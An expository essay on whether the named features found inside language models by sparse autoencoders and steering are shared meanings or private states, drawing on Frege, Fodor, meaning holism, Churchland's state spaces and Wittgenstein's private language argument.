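# Whether AI internal representations are shared meanings or private states

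## What a feature is, and three ways in which it could be private

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how a network is trained but not what it learns. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers what the network has learned. Interpretability researchers look for parts of the network that stand for something recognisable and give them ordinary names, such as "coffee" or "legal language". Philosophers have long asked what it takes for two people to have the same concept, and the same question applies to a named pattern in a network. The pattern might be a concept that people and other networks could also have, or it might be a peculiarity of one network or of the method that found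 it.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, broke down the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model, into about 34 million components (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). They named one of these, number 31,164,353, "Golden Gate Bridge". The passages on which it was most active were essentially all references to the bridge. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers had used only text to find the component.

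To justify the name, Templeton and colleagues set out to show specificity, meaning that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the component is active, and influence on behaviour, meaning that changing the component changes the output in a relevant way. To test specificity, they had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well roughly a thousand activations fitted the proposed name. The strong activations all fitted well, but the component was also weakly active for other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a name taken from the strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the component is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The researchers had also picked this component because it was easy to interpret, so an average one would presumably fit its name less well.

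### From numbers to named directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, and that some layer produces (4, 3) for the word "bridge". We can draw this activation as an arrow that goes four steps right and three up. The arrow for (8, 6) is twice as long but points in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is 1 between (4, 3) and (8, 6), 0.8 between (4, 3) and (1, 0), and 0 between (4, 3) and (−3, 4), which are perpendicular.

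Researchers care about directions because networks seem to encode many meaningful properties as directions. In a famous early result, the arrow for "king" minus the arrow for "man" plus the arrow for "woman" landed close to the arrow for "queen". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that treating properties as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but they list counterexamples, including properties that a network spreads over several interacting parts of the space.

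A linear probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations, labels each one "about a bridge" or "not about a bridge", and fits one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is positive for the bridge group. With weights 1 and −1, the activation (4, 3) gives 4 − 3 = 1, a yes, and (1, 3) gives 1 − 3 = −2, a no. An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use that information, and that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

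A sparse autoencoder needs no such advance choice. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of coefficients $f_i$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction $d_i$ of length 1 and adds up the results, so as to rebuild $x$. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

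$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \text{where } \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. The term with $\lambda$ penalises the total size of the coefficients, and $b$ is a constant. If $b$ is zero and the dictionary holds the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (4, 3) can be rebuilt exactly as either 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.8, 0.6). The coefficients add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the single direction.

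The little dictionary has more directions than an activation has numbers, three against two, and so do real dictionaries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed in very small networks that training can pack more properties into an activation than it has numbers, by assigning them directions that overlap a little. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these properties. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the 34 million coefficients were above zero on an average token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the real ones, so the dictionary may miss up to 35 per cent. About 65 per cent of the features were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

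The formula rewards accuracy and economy, and has no term for bridges or for meaning. The names come afterwards. Usually a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, and the researchers then check how well that description predicts the feature's activity on new passages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that descriptions can score highly on this test even when the structure described is random.

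Steering provides evidence about behaviour. A researcher changes a feature's coefficient partway through a computation, and the later layers work from the altered numbers. Holding the coefficient of (0.8, 0.6) at 50 instead of 5 would turn (4, 3) into (40, 30). When Templeton and colleagues asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, the model advised walking. With a "transit infrastructure" feature held at five times its highest natural value, it advised walking across the bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the same methods on Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. They extracted features and steered with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and they had trouble distinguishing features with related themes.

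Ronge and colleagues judge names by two conditions, which they take from Freiesleben. The named part must be active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and manipulating it must change the role of the concept in the output. Templeton and colleagues set a similar standard, but their condition on activity, specificity, is the converse of Freiesleben's, since it requires the concept to be present whenever the part is active. A "coffee" feature that is also active on coffins could therefore meet Freiesleben's condition and still fail on specificity. A name would deserve full trust only if the part met both conditions on activity and steering confirmed the name. Even then, according to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows only that changing the part changes the output under the conditions tested.

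### Vehicle and content

"Feature 31,164,353" could refer to a direction inside Claude 3 Sonnet or to what that direction represents, the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use "feature" for both, and they distinguish the two using the standard philosophical terms "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents, which may be an object, a property, a category or a whole fact. Williams had already collected examples of the confusion in an essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, where he compares vehicle and content to the lines on a map and the territory they depict.

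Recent papers still differ on whether features are vehicles or contents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines them as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts", which makes them vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as "human-interpretable properties that are encoded by model activations", which makes them contents, and credits the definition to Templeton and colleagues. Templeton and colleagues use the word in both senses, introducing it for meaningful concepts and applying it a few paragraphs later to the units of the autoencoder. This ambiguity is usually harmless, but it matters when someone asks whether two models have the same feature, because the answer may be no for the vehicles and yes for the contents.

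Some definitions of a feature also settle whether features can be private before anyone examines a network. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in 2022 and said they were not overly attached to any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes a mixture of cat and car as good a feature as cat. The second counts only properties that people can understand. This would exclude any chemical structure that nobody understands yet but that a system such as AlphaFold might rely on to predict how proteins fold. The third counts properties to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a single unit of the network. They wrote with this third definition in mind, though they granted that it was slightly circular. The second definition rules out features whose meaning is closed to people, and the third guarantees that features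 recur across sufficiently large networks.

Barez and colleagues have a version of the same problem. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, then introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Their formal definition of a feature no longer requires the concept to be human-interpretable. Joshi and colleagues define a feature geometrically, as a subspace, meaning a direction or the flat region that several directions span. Whether a feature means anything then needs separate evidence. This report uses their definition because it leaves the disputed question open.

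### Private in access, in vehicle, in content

Something is private in access if only one party could know it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the meaning of "private", with perceptions and bodily sensations as the traditional examples. Activations are not private in this way, because anyone who has the network can record, copy and overwrite every number it computes. All the methods described above begin with such recordings. Ronge and colleagues could not inspect Claude 3 Sonnet, but only because Anthropic does not release the network.

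Researchers are still investigating a weaker, related idea, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model that interprets itself can draw on internal information that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour alone. The evidence they review is mixed. Models sometimes report a concept that experimenters have injected into their activations, but Song and colleagues found that models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predict that of other models. The hypothesis compares the model with an outsider who sees only behaviour. An outsider with the activations has the internal information too, so even clear confirmation would show that the model has an advantage, not exclusive access. None of this addresses experience. If a network had sensations, it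 might not be possible to determine what they were like from its recorded activations.

A feature is private in vehicle if its pattern is particular to one network. Elhage and colleagues describe a simple way to produce such a case by applying any reversible transformation to all of a model's word vectors and its inverse to the weights that come next. The inverse undoes the change, so the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, although its internal numbers are different. In the two-number example, a quarter turn would change the bridge direction from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine similarity between old and new would be 0. Since the two models' outputs are identical, it would be odd to conclude from the numbers alone that one has a concept the other lacks.

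So a private vehicle can carry a shared meaning. Philosophers accept this for people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that a diary in a personal code is not a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, since somebody else could in principle decipher it. A pattern can also be specific to a dictionary rather than to the network, if training a second dictionary on the same activations yields different directions.

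Privacy of content is the disputed case. A feature is private in content if no other thinker could have the meaning it carries. The encyclopedia entry *Private Language Problem* distinguishes this from privacy of access by listing two theses. The first is that a person could not use a word with a meaning that nobody else could understand, and the second is that a person could not use words for objects that nobody else could know.

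The AlphaFold example falls well short of private content, because chemists may come to understand a structure they do not yet understand, and they can coin a word for it if they lack one. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, the right test may make it possible to describe a feature that nobody can describe now. To show that nobody else could have the feature's meaning, one would need to say what it is to have the same meaning. Many philosophers require that different thinkers be able to share a concept, a requirement known as publicity, but they disagree about what sharing a concept consists in.

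### Four candidate rules of sameness

Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a vehicle represents: its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles, or a structural match between the internal activity and some outside domain. Such proposals yield four main candidate rules for when two features have the same content.

- Role inside the system: two features have the same content if they do the same work, so that similar inputs activate them and they affect other features and the output in similar ways.
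- Place in a similarity structure: two features have the same content if each occupies the same position in its system's pattern of likenesses, with "bridge" nearer to "tunnel" than to "soup" in both.
- Translatability: two features have the same content if a systematic mapping between the systems carries one to the other, and the translated feature still works in its new surroundings.
- Ties to world and community: two features have the same content if they depend in the right way on the same things, such as the actual bridge in San Francisco, or on the same community's use of a word.

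The rules can disagree even in the two-number example. If, instead of turning the arrows, we multiply the first number of every activation by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, the outputs stay the same. But the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) become (10, 0) and (8, 0.6), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.8 to about 0.997. Nothing has changed under the rule of role, but under a rule that measures likeness with cosines, two directions that were easy to tell apart are now almost the same.

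## What it takes for two thinkers to have the same concept

When two rules for deciding whether thinkers have the same concept disagree, we can choose between them only if we know what we need the answer for. Philosophers argued about this question in the case of people long before anyone compared two networks. Much of the argument goes back to *On Sense and Reference*, where the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what belongs to one mind from what many minds can grasp.

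### Ideas and thoughts

A name such as "the Moon" has a reference, which is the Moon itself, and a sense, which is the way the name presents the Moon. Each person who hears the name also has what Frege calls an idea, an inner image of the thing that comes from that person's memories and often carries feelings with it. Frege compares the three to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image that the lens projects inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on an observer's retina to the idea. The image in the telescope shows the Moon from only one standpoint, but several observers could use it. Each observer has a separate retinal image, and because eyes differ in shape, two of these images would hardly match even in outline.

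Frege needs senses as well as references because two names can present one thing in different ways. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who does not know this might believe that the Sun lights up the morning star and deny that it lights up the evening star. Ideas vary even when the sense stays the same. A painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse, and still all understand the name. Two people who picture the same thing each have their own idea of it, but they can grasp the same sense.

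The sense of a whole sentence is a thought. In "The Thought" (1918), Frege argued that thoughts cannot be ideas, and Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, reconstructs part of his case. Two people look at the same tree. Each has private visual impressions, which differ because their retinal images differ. If private impressions were all they had, they could neither agree nor disagree about where the tree stands, just as one diner's sigh of contentment does not contradict another's groan of discomfort. Since they can disagree, seeing the tree must involve more than impressions. On Rousse's reading, it involves grasping a thought, that there is a tree over there, which a companion can accept or reject. Frege also placed thoughts in a "third realm" that is neither physical nor mental. Rousse reads this as redescribing the difference between asserting something and venting a feeling,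 but the argument from disagreement does not depend on what kind of thing thoughts are.

Frege allowed one exception to his view that different people can grasp the same thought. He wrote that each person is aware of himself in a special way that nobody else shares, so when Dr Lauben thinks in this way that he was wounded, only Dr Lauben can grasp the thought. Commentators still dispute the passage, and Skiba's *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts* describes a compromise on which all thoughts are public but some senses are private. If Frege was right about Dr Lauben, some content is private, but it comes from a thinker's relation to himself. The example therefore gives no reason to expect private content in an AI model's feature for coffee or bridges.

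An activation is like an idea in Frege's terminology in that it occurs in one system at one time. Two copies of a model that receive the same sentence each compute their own activation, even if the numbers are identical. Frege thought that nobody could compare two people's ideas exactly, because nobody can have both in one consciousness. Researchers can compare two activations directly, but that would not settle whether two systems share a sense, because different activations can carry the same content.

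### The publicity requirement

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made sharing a condition that any theory of concepts has to meet. If everybody else's concept of water differed from his, he wrote in a passage that Lalumera (2005) quotes in *Are Concepts Public?*, it would be "literally true that only I have ever wanted a drink of water". With the case of disagreement added, which Fodor pressed in joint work with Ernie Lepore, the argument runs like this:

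1. We explain what people do by general laws about their beliefs and desires, such as "thirsty people seek water", and one such law covers many people.
2. People also agree and disagree, and two people disagree only when one accepts and the other rejects the same claim.
3. Both facts require that different people can have the same beliefs and desires, or consider the same claim.
4. Concepts are the components of beliefs, desires and claims, so people who have the same belief must have the concepts that make it up.
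5. Therefore different people can have the same concepts.

Misenheimer, in *The Publicity of Concepts*, adds that we rely on shared thoughts to tell a real dispute from one in which people talk past each other. Two people who argue about the colour of a garment may or may not be talking about the same subject. If hardly anyone shared a thought, hardly any dispute would be real, and the distinction would lose its use. Interpretability researchers face the same problem of telling whether a dispute is real when two of them each find a "coffee" feature in a different model and disagree about what coffee features do.

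Fodor used the publicity requirement against most psychological theories of concepts. Many of these theories identify a concept with a set of abilities for sorting things, which might rest on a typical image, a stock of remembered examples or a small theory. People differ in their experience of dogs and in the abilities they use to recognise them and predict their behaviour. If a concept consists of such abilities, no two people have quite the same concept of a dog. Fodor therefore preferred atomism, on which a concept has no inner structure and counts as a concept of dogs simply because it refers to dogs. On this view, anyone who can think about dogs has the same concept of them.

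Atomism easily explains how two people can share a concept, perhaps too easily. The morning star and the evening star are the same planet, so if reference alone determined concepts, we would have one concept where Frege found two senses. An atomist can add that the two mental symbols differ in form, but must then explain how two people can have symbols of the same form. Misenheimer argues that Fodor's own theory fails the test he set for others, as does every theory on which individuals possess their concepts independently of one another. According to Misenheimer, all these theories count so many subtle individual differences that two people's concepts are merely very similar.

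### Whether similar concepts are enough

The third step of the argument is the weak one, because a law might cover many people whose desires are merely alike. Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz made this objection to Fodor. In their view, the thing to explain is coordinated behaviour, such as people pointing to the same animal when they use the word "mule", or going to a chiropractor when their backs hurt. People don't need identical concepts for that. Two people can represent a cat by some of the same characteristics, and we can measure how many they share.

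Lalumera defends Clark and Prinz by separating three possible meanings of "public". All three require two thinkers' concepts to refer to the same things, but they differ in what they require of cognitive content, which is whatever distinguishes two concepts of one thing.

| Reading of "public" | Reference | Cognitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Strong identity | the same | the same |
| Similarity | the same | similar |
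| Functional identity | the same | may differ |

Only strong identity rules out the theories that Fodor attacks. He also argued against requiring only similarity. Suppose two people's concepts of dogs are similar because they share many beliefs about dogs. Those beliefs have concepts as components, such as the concept of barking. If the two people's concepts of barking are identical, then similarity depends on identity. If they are only similar, we have to explain that similarity too, and the same problem arises again.

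Lalumera answers that the similarity between two concepts could rest on things that are not themselves concepts, such as stored percepts, typical images or an ability to tell shapes apart, rather than on shared beliefs. This stops the regress of comparing concepts by comparing further concepts, as long as we can tell whether two stored images are alike without asking what they mean.

She also reverses part of Fodor's argument. To start a conversation about the Eiffel Tower, two people each need only some way of keeping track of it. One may know it from postcards and the other from living in Paris. As they talk, they exchange information, and their concepts become more alike. Communication therefore requires only functional identity and produces similarity. This is the right order for concepts such as mortgage or election that people acquire mainly through language. Her account assumes that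 experience can change concepts, which a strict nativist, who thinks concepts are inborn, would deny.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, question what use similarity of meaning would be. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true while Nixon lay in a coma on his deathbed, when it should be false. We can understand endlessly many phrases because "brown" contributes the same meaning to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", but similarity is not reliably preserved when words are combined. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions. Fodor and Lepore expect translation based on similar meanings to fail for the same reason in languages with endlessly many sentences, since a translator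 has to work out the meanings of new sentences from those of familiar words. They argue that similarity is also inadequate for explaining behaviour, because someone who wants a diamond need not want an imitation, even one made to resemble a real diamond.

These examples are good ones against a theory that relies on similarity alone, but they are weaker against Lalumera's similarity reading, which keeps sameness of reference. Two speakers can both use "dead" for exactly the property of being dead while associating somewhat different information with it, and the concepts of a diamond and its imitation differ in reference however alike the two look. Frege's case is the hard one for the similarity reading. Someone's concepts of the morning star and the evening star have the same reference and may be very similar in cognitive content, since both stars are bright and low in the sky, yet that person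 can accept a claim about one and reject it about the other. Defenders of the similarity reading would need to specify how much similarity is enough, given that a small difference matters a great deal in this case.

The similarity reading faces a further problem when applied to features in networks, because nobody has yet shown that the two features refer to anything. A person who keeps track of the Eiffel Tower can point at it. A researcher who finds a direction that is active on text about the tower still has to show that the direction refers to the tower and not to, say, a style of travel writing.

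### Holism

The difficulty for sharing becomes worse if the meaning of one item depends on all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines holism as the view that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. It gives this general form for many of the arguments in its favour:

1. Some of the inferences people make with an expression are part of its meaning.
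2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all of them are.

The word "squirrel" is linked to "animal", which is linked to "koala", which is linked to "Australia", and chains of this kind connect every word to every other. Atomists deny that a word's meaning depends on its links to other words. Molecularists think it depends on only a few of the inferences that link them, but then they must say which ones. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is any principled line between claims that are true because of what words mean and claims that are true because of how the world is. Some recent philosophers are more hopeful about drawing such a line, but it remains controversial.

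Without a line between the beliefs that fix a concept's meaning and those that don't, people with different beliefs could not share concepts. A visitor who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle zoo would change what she means by "elephant" and, through the inferences that connect her concepts, what she means by everything else. Two people could never disagree about whether dogs make good pets, because the one who rejected the sentence "dogs make good pets" would mean something different by it. Nobody could change their mind about dogs either, since the claim they now reject would differ from the one they used to accept. People could communicate only if they already agreed about everything, and then they would have nothing to tell each other.

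The first of the four candidate rules, role inside the system, becomes holistic if every connection counts. Two networks with different weights would then share no content, and neither would a single network before and after a training step that changed any relevant connection. The rule would answer the question about private features only by making every feature private, including those that behave alike on every test anyone has run.

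Many holists say that two people need only mean similar things by a word, not the same thing, but Fodor's regress applies to this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a holist says a husband and wife mean similar things by "cat" because they both believe that cats make good pets, this assumes that they mean the same by "pet", which a holist has to deny. It also notes that some pairs of people don't have even similar meanings. Someone who has never been to Omaha may share almost none of a native's associations with the name.

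Holists can also reply that only some beliefs matter in a given conversation. If a host offers sugar with the coffee, the belief that sugar is sweet and white matters, but the guest's views on the sugar trade don't, so the two can mean the same thing by "sugar" during the exchange. This reply works less well when they disagree about something relevant, because the disputed belief would then be part of what each of them means. Alternatively, holists can divide meaning into a holistic part that explains a person's behaviour and a non-holistic part, such as reference, that people share. Fodor and Lepore asked what would hold the two parts together, objecting that on such a theory a word might have all the psychological associations of "water" but refer to the number four.

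### Meaning as a position in a space

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, proposed a way to measure how alike two concepts are without referring to shared beliefs. He illustrated it with a space of faces. Each dimension stands for a property that affects whether people judge faces to look alike, such as the width of the nose, and each face has a position on every dimension. Churchland drew three dimensions and guessed that the human brain uses at least twenty. Faces that look alike are close together. If concepts in general are regions of such a space, we can measure how alike two concepts are by the distance between them.

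Fodor and Lepore reply that the distances depend entirely on the dimensions. If we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the person, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike. So someone has to say which dimensions are right. Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives a dimension its meaning. Churchland cannot say that the meaning of "red" is its position in the space if red is one of the dimensions that define positions. He could say that the dimension means red because red things cause activity along it. But then the concept of a dog could also get its meaning directly from dogs, and positions in the space would not be needed to explain meaning.

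Their third objection bears most directly on sharing. Suppose one person's space places Nebraska on a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, and another person has never heard of Guadalajara. The similarity between their concepts of Nebraska is then undefined, because the notation defines distance only within a single space. Adding dimensions can also undo a match that seemed perfect. Two people may agree exactly on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. But if one of them also has a dimension for being alive, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles, they hardly seem to share the concept of a rock. People may also share dimensions but weight them differently, as when one person thinks being well read matters in a philosopher but not in an engineer, and another thinks the reverse.

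Churchland took his answer from work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, then a manuscript, which they published in 2000. They compared artificial networks through the distances inside each network. The comparison has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same set of inputs and record the activation for each.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of activations.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

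With $n$ inputs, each list of distances has $n(n-1)/2$ entries however many units the network has, so the lists always match in length. The correlation is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other, and near 0 if the two have no linear relation. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with different numbers of internal units on the same categorisation task and reported that their patterns of distances were similar. Churchland claimed that this measure can show similarity despite differences in wiring, sensory input and the number of neurons.

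An invented example shows why distances are a better guide than coordinates. Three models each have one activation for "cat", one for "dog" and one for "car".

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Model B | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) |
| Model C | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |

Model B is model A after a quarter turn. The arrow for "cat" in A is therefore perpendicular to the arrow for "cat" in B, so their cosine similarity is 0, and the same is true of "dog" and "car". A word-by-word comparison shows no similarity between the models. But a turn preserves every cosine and straight-line distance within a model, so in both models the cosine is 0.8 between cat and dog, 0 between cat and car, and 0.6 between dog and car.

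Model C has three numbers per activation, so we cannot compute a cosine between its "cat" and A's "cat", but we can still compare the distances within each model. In A they are about 0.63 from cat to dog, 0.89 from dog to car and 1.41 from cat to car. In C they are 2, about 2.24 and 3. The correlation between the two lists is 0.99, but a high correlation is easy to get by chance with only three pairs, so a proper comparison needs many more items.

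Comparing distances answers the charge that likeness across different spaces is undefined, at least for networks. It can also handle the lively rocks example, because someone who thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles will probably place rocks nearer to animals than other people do. The distances will reflect this difference as long as the test includes some animals. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons, and current methods for comparing brains with networks rely on this advantage.

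Fodor and Lepore thought that Churchland had switched from comparing meanings to comparing neural activity. The dimensions of his face space stand for properties of faces, whereas the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, and a position in it records how active each neuron is. A method that matches brain states across brains of different sizes does not automatically match what those states mean. Fodor and Lepore give the example of a group of neurons whose activity causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons were in a larger brain, with the connections between them intact, the same activity might no longer cause flight, or have any effect.

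Part of this criticism does not apply to Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Fodor and Lepore take the proposal to be that a smaller space fits inside a larger one that includes all its dimensions, but a correlation of distances needs no shared dimensions. Their main objection still holds, as we can see by adding a fourth model with "spoon" at (1, 0), "fork" at (0.8, 0.6) and "cloud" at (0, 1). If we pair cat with spoon, dog with fork and car with cloud, the fourth model matches A perfectly, yet nobody would conclude that its "spoon" activation means cat. We reject the match because we know which inputs produced the activations, and the distances do not contain that information. In Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, the experimenter supplies it at the start by giving both networks the same inputs. Their measure therefore finds similar structure among items that someone has already paired by their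 connections to the world. Accidental matches may become rare in a larger set of items, but experiments would have to establish that.

Distances also depend on how each dimension is scaled. Multiplying the first number of every activation in A by ten, and adjusting the weights to compensate, changes both distances and cosines without affecting what the model does. The distances become about 2.09, 8.01 and 10.05, and their correlation with the original ones falls to 0.89. A rotation also leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but it preserves the distances. Anyone who uses distances to test for shared meaning therefore has to justify the scale on which they measure them.

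### Stability in language models

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend holism using language models as evidence. These models rest on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The simplest models count how often words occur near each other. In the paper's made-up example, "dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times, near "bark" 77 times and near "wing" 3 times, which gives the vector (50, 77, 3). The vector for "cat" is (48, 4, 2) and the vector for "bird" is (0, 10, 47). The cosine similarity is about 0.61 between "dog" and "cat" and about 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". A word's meaning in such a model consists of its relations to other words, so the model is holistic.

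The dimensions here are counts of neighbouring words, and in neural models they usually have no interpretation. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that they don't need the kind of list of basic meanings that Fodor and Lepore demanded from Churchland. The number of dimensions is then a practical choice, which engineers make by testing how well the model performs.

They go on to distinguish two kinds of instability. Absolute instability is change in a word's position. Differential instability is change in its distances from other words relative to one another. Turning the whole space changes every position and leaves the relations alone, so they hold that only differential instability could threaten communication. (They include city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis, among the measures that any turn preserves. That is a slip: an eighth of a turn takes the point (1, 0)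 from a city-block distance of 1 from the origin to one of about 1.41.)

To measure differential instability, they built models and then added text. The first model counted words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They added a short story by Ernest Hemingway of just under 1,500 words and compared the nearest neighbours of selected words before and after. "Know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway three times, hardly changed. Its cosine with "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nearest neighbours were the same words in the same order. For "glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times, all nine nearest neighbours were replaced. They included "chandeliers" and "prisms" before the story was added, and "saucer" and "waiter" afterwards.

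The second test used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. Grindrod and colleagues trained one version on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same text plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some 21 million words. "Atomism" occurs nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours in the first version were still among the ten nearest in the second, in a different order. For "can", all ten stayed and two near the bottom swapped places. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical text also differ, and some of these changes may be due to chance. It is still plausible that words with a long and consistent record of use change less than rare words.

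Grindrod and colleagues describe the two versions of "know" as "near-identical meanings" and conclude that meaning is stable enough for communication. They acknowledge the question of how similar meanings must be, and give two answers. The first is that communication can succeed to different degrees. For example, a guest says he likes peas, the host serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes, and only then do they notice that they understood "peas" a little differently. The second is to find the threshold experimentally by observing when people complain that communication has broken down.

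This gives similarity of meaning a clear, measurable sense, but it doesn't establish that two meanings are identical. Adding Hemingway's story changed every cosine reported for the neighbours of "know". If all relations count towards meaning, as strict holism requires, then the meaning of "know" changed too. It stayed the same only if we ignore small differences and distant words. Ignoring them may be sensible, but it means choosing which relations matter, and justifying such a choice was the old problem for molecularists. A cut-off at ten neighbours is convenient for a table, but there is no argument that words beyond the cut-off don't contribute to meaning.

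Similarity above a threshold also differs from identity because it isn't transitive. Suppose we decide that two vectors have the same meaning if their cosine is at least 0.8. Then (1, 0) has the same meaning as (0.8, 0.6), and (0.8, 0.6) has the same meaning as (0.28, 0.96). But the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.28, 0.96) is only 0.28, so the first and last vectors would differ in meaning even though each means the same as the middle one. A threshold like this could be good enough for deciding whether a guest will like the peas, but not for Fodor's argument, which needs one belief that many people have.

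The experiments also compare a body of text with a larger one that contains it. Two speakers are rarely in that position, since each has heard many things the other has not. Two models trained on separate collections of text would be a fairer comparison, and the results for "glass" suggest they could differ a good deal on rarer words.

Finally, the comparison of neighbours depends on spelling. We can say that "know" kept its neighbour "understand" because the same strings of letters occur in both models. This is how Grindrod and colleagues avoid the circularity of shared meanings that presuppose other shared meanings, and it works for words. But features in a sparse autoencoder have no spelling. They are numbered, and the number of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would pick out something unrelated, or nothing, in another autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers therefore need some other way to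 decide which features of the two systems correspond before they can check whether two features have the same neighbours.

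## Whether a feature can be applied correctly or wrongly

Anyone who asks whether two features have the same content assumes that each has content. One mark of a concept is that people can misapply it. Someone who sees a pony in the fog and thinks "that's a big dog" has made a mistake, because the concept of a dog doesn't cover ponies, even when a pony brings it to mind. Snow also responds to its surroundings by melting in warm weather, but that response can't be correct or incorrect. If a "coffee" feature is active on the word "coffin", the feature may have been misapplied, as the concept of a dog was, or researchers may just have given it a bad name.

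Wittgenstein asked what it takes for a mistake to be possible. His test case was a language that only its speaker could understand.

### The diarist's "S"

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary about a recurring sensation and writes "S" whenever she has it. Nothing in her behaviour shows that she has the sensation, and no ordinary word describes it, since either would give other people a way to learn the sign. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, runs roughly like this:

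1. The diarist cannot explain "S" in words, because then the sign would not be private.
2. So she has to define it by concentrating on the sensation and writing "S".
3. This defines something only if it fixes how she is to use "S" afterwards.
4. Some days later she writes "S" again. If "S" now means the kind of sensation she is having at this moment, the entry cannot be false, because the same sensation supplies both its meaning and its truth.
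5. If "S" means the kind of sensation she named on the first day, there has to be a fact about which kind that was, apart from her present impression that she is having it again. Nothing in the story provides such a fact.
6. So whatever seems right to her is right. That leaves no difference between being right and being wrong, and "S" means nothing, even to her.

The fifth step is hard because any two sensations are alike in some ways and different in others, and concentrating on the first one did not settle which likenesses count. The diarist may feel sure that she remembers, but Wittgenstein compares relying on that feeling to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that what it says is true.

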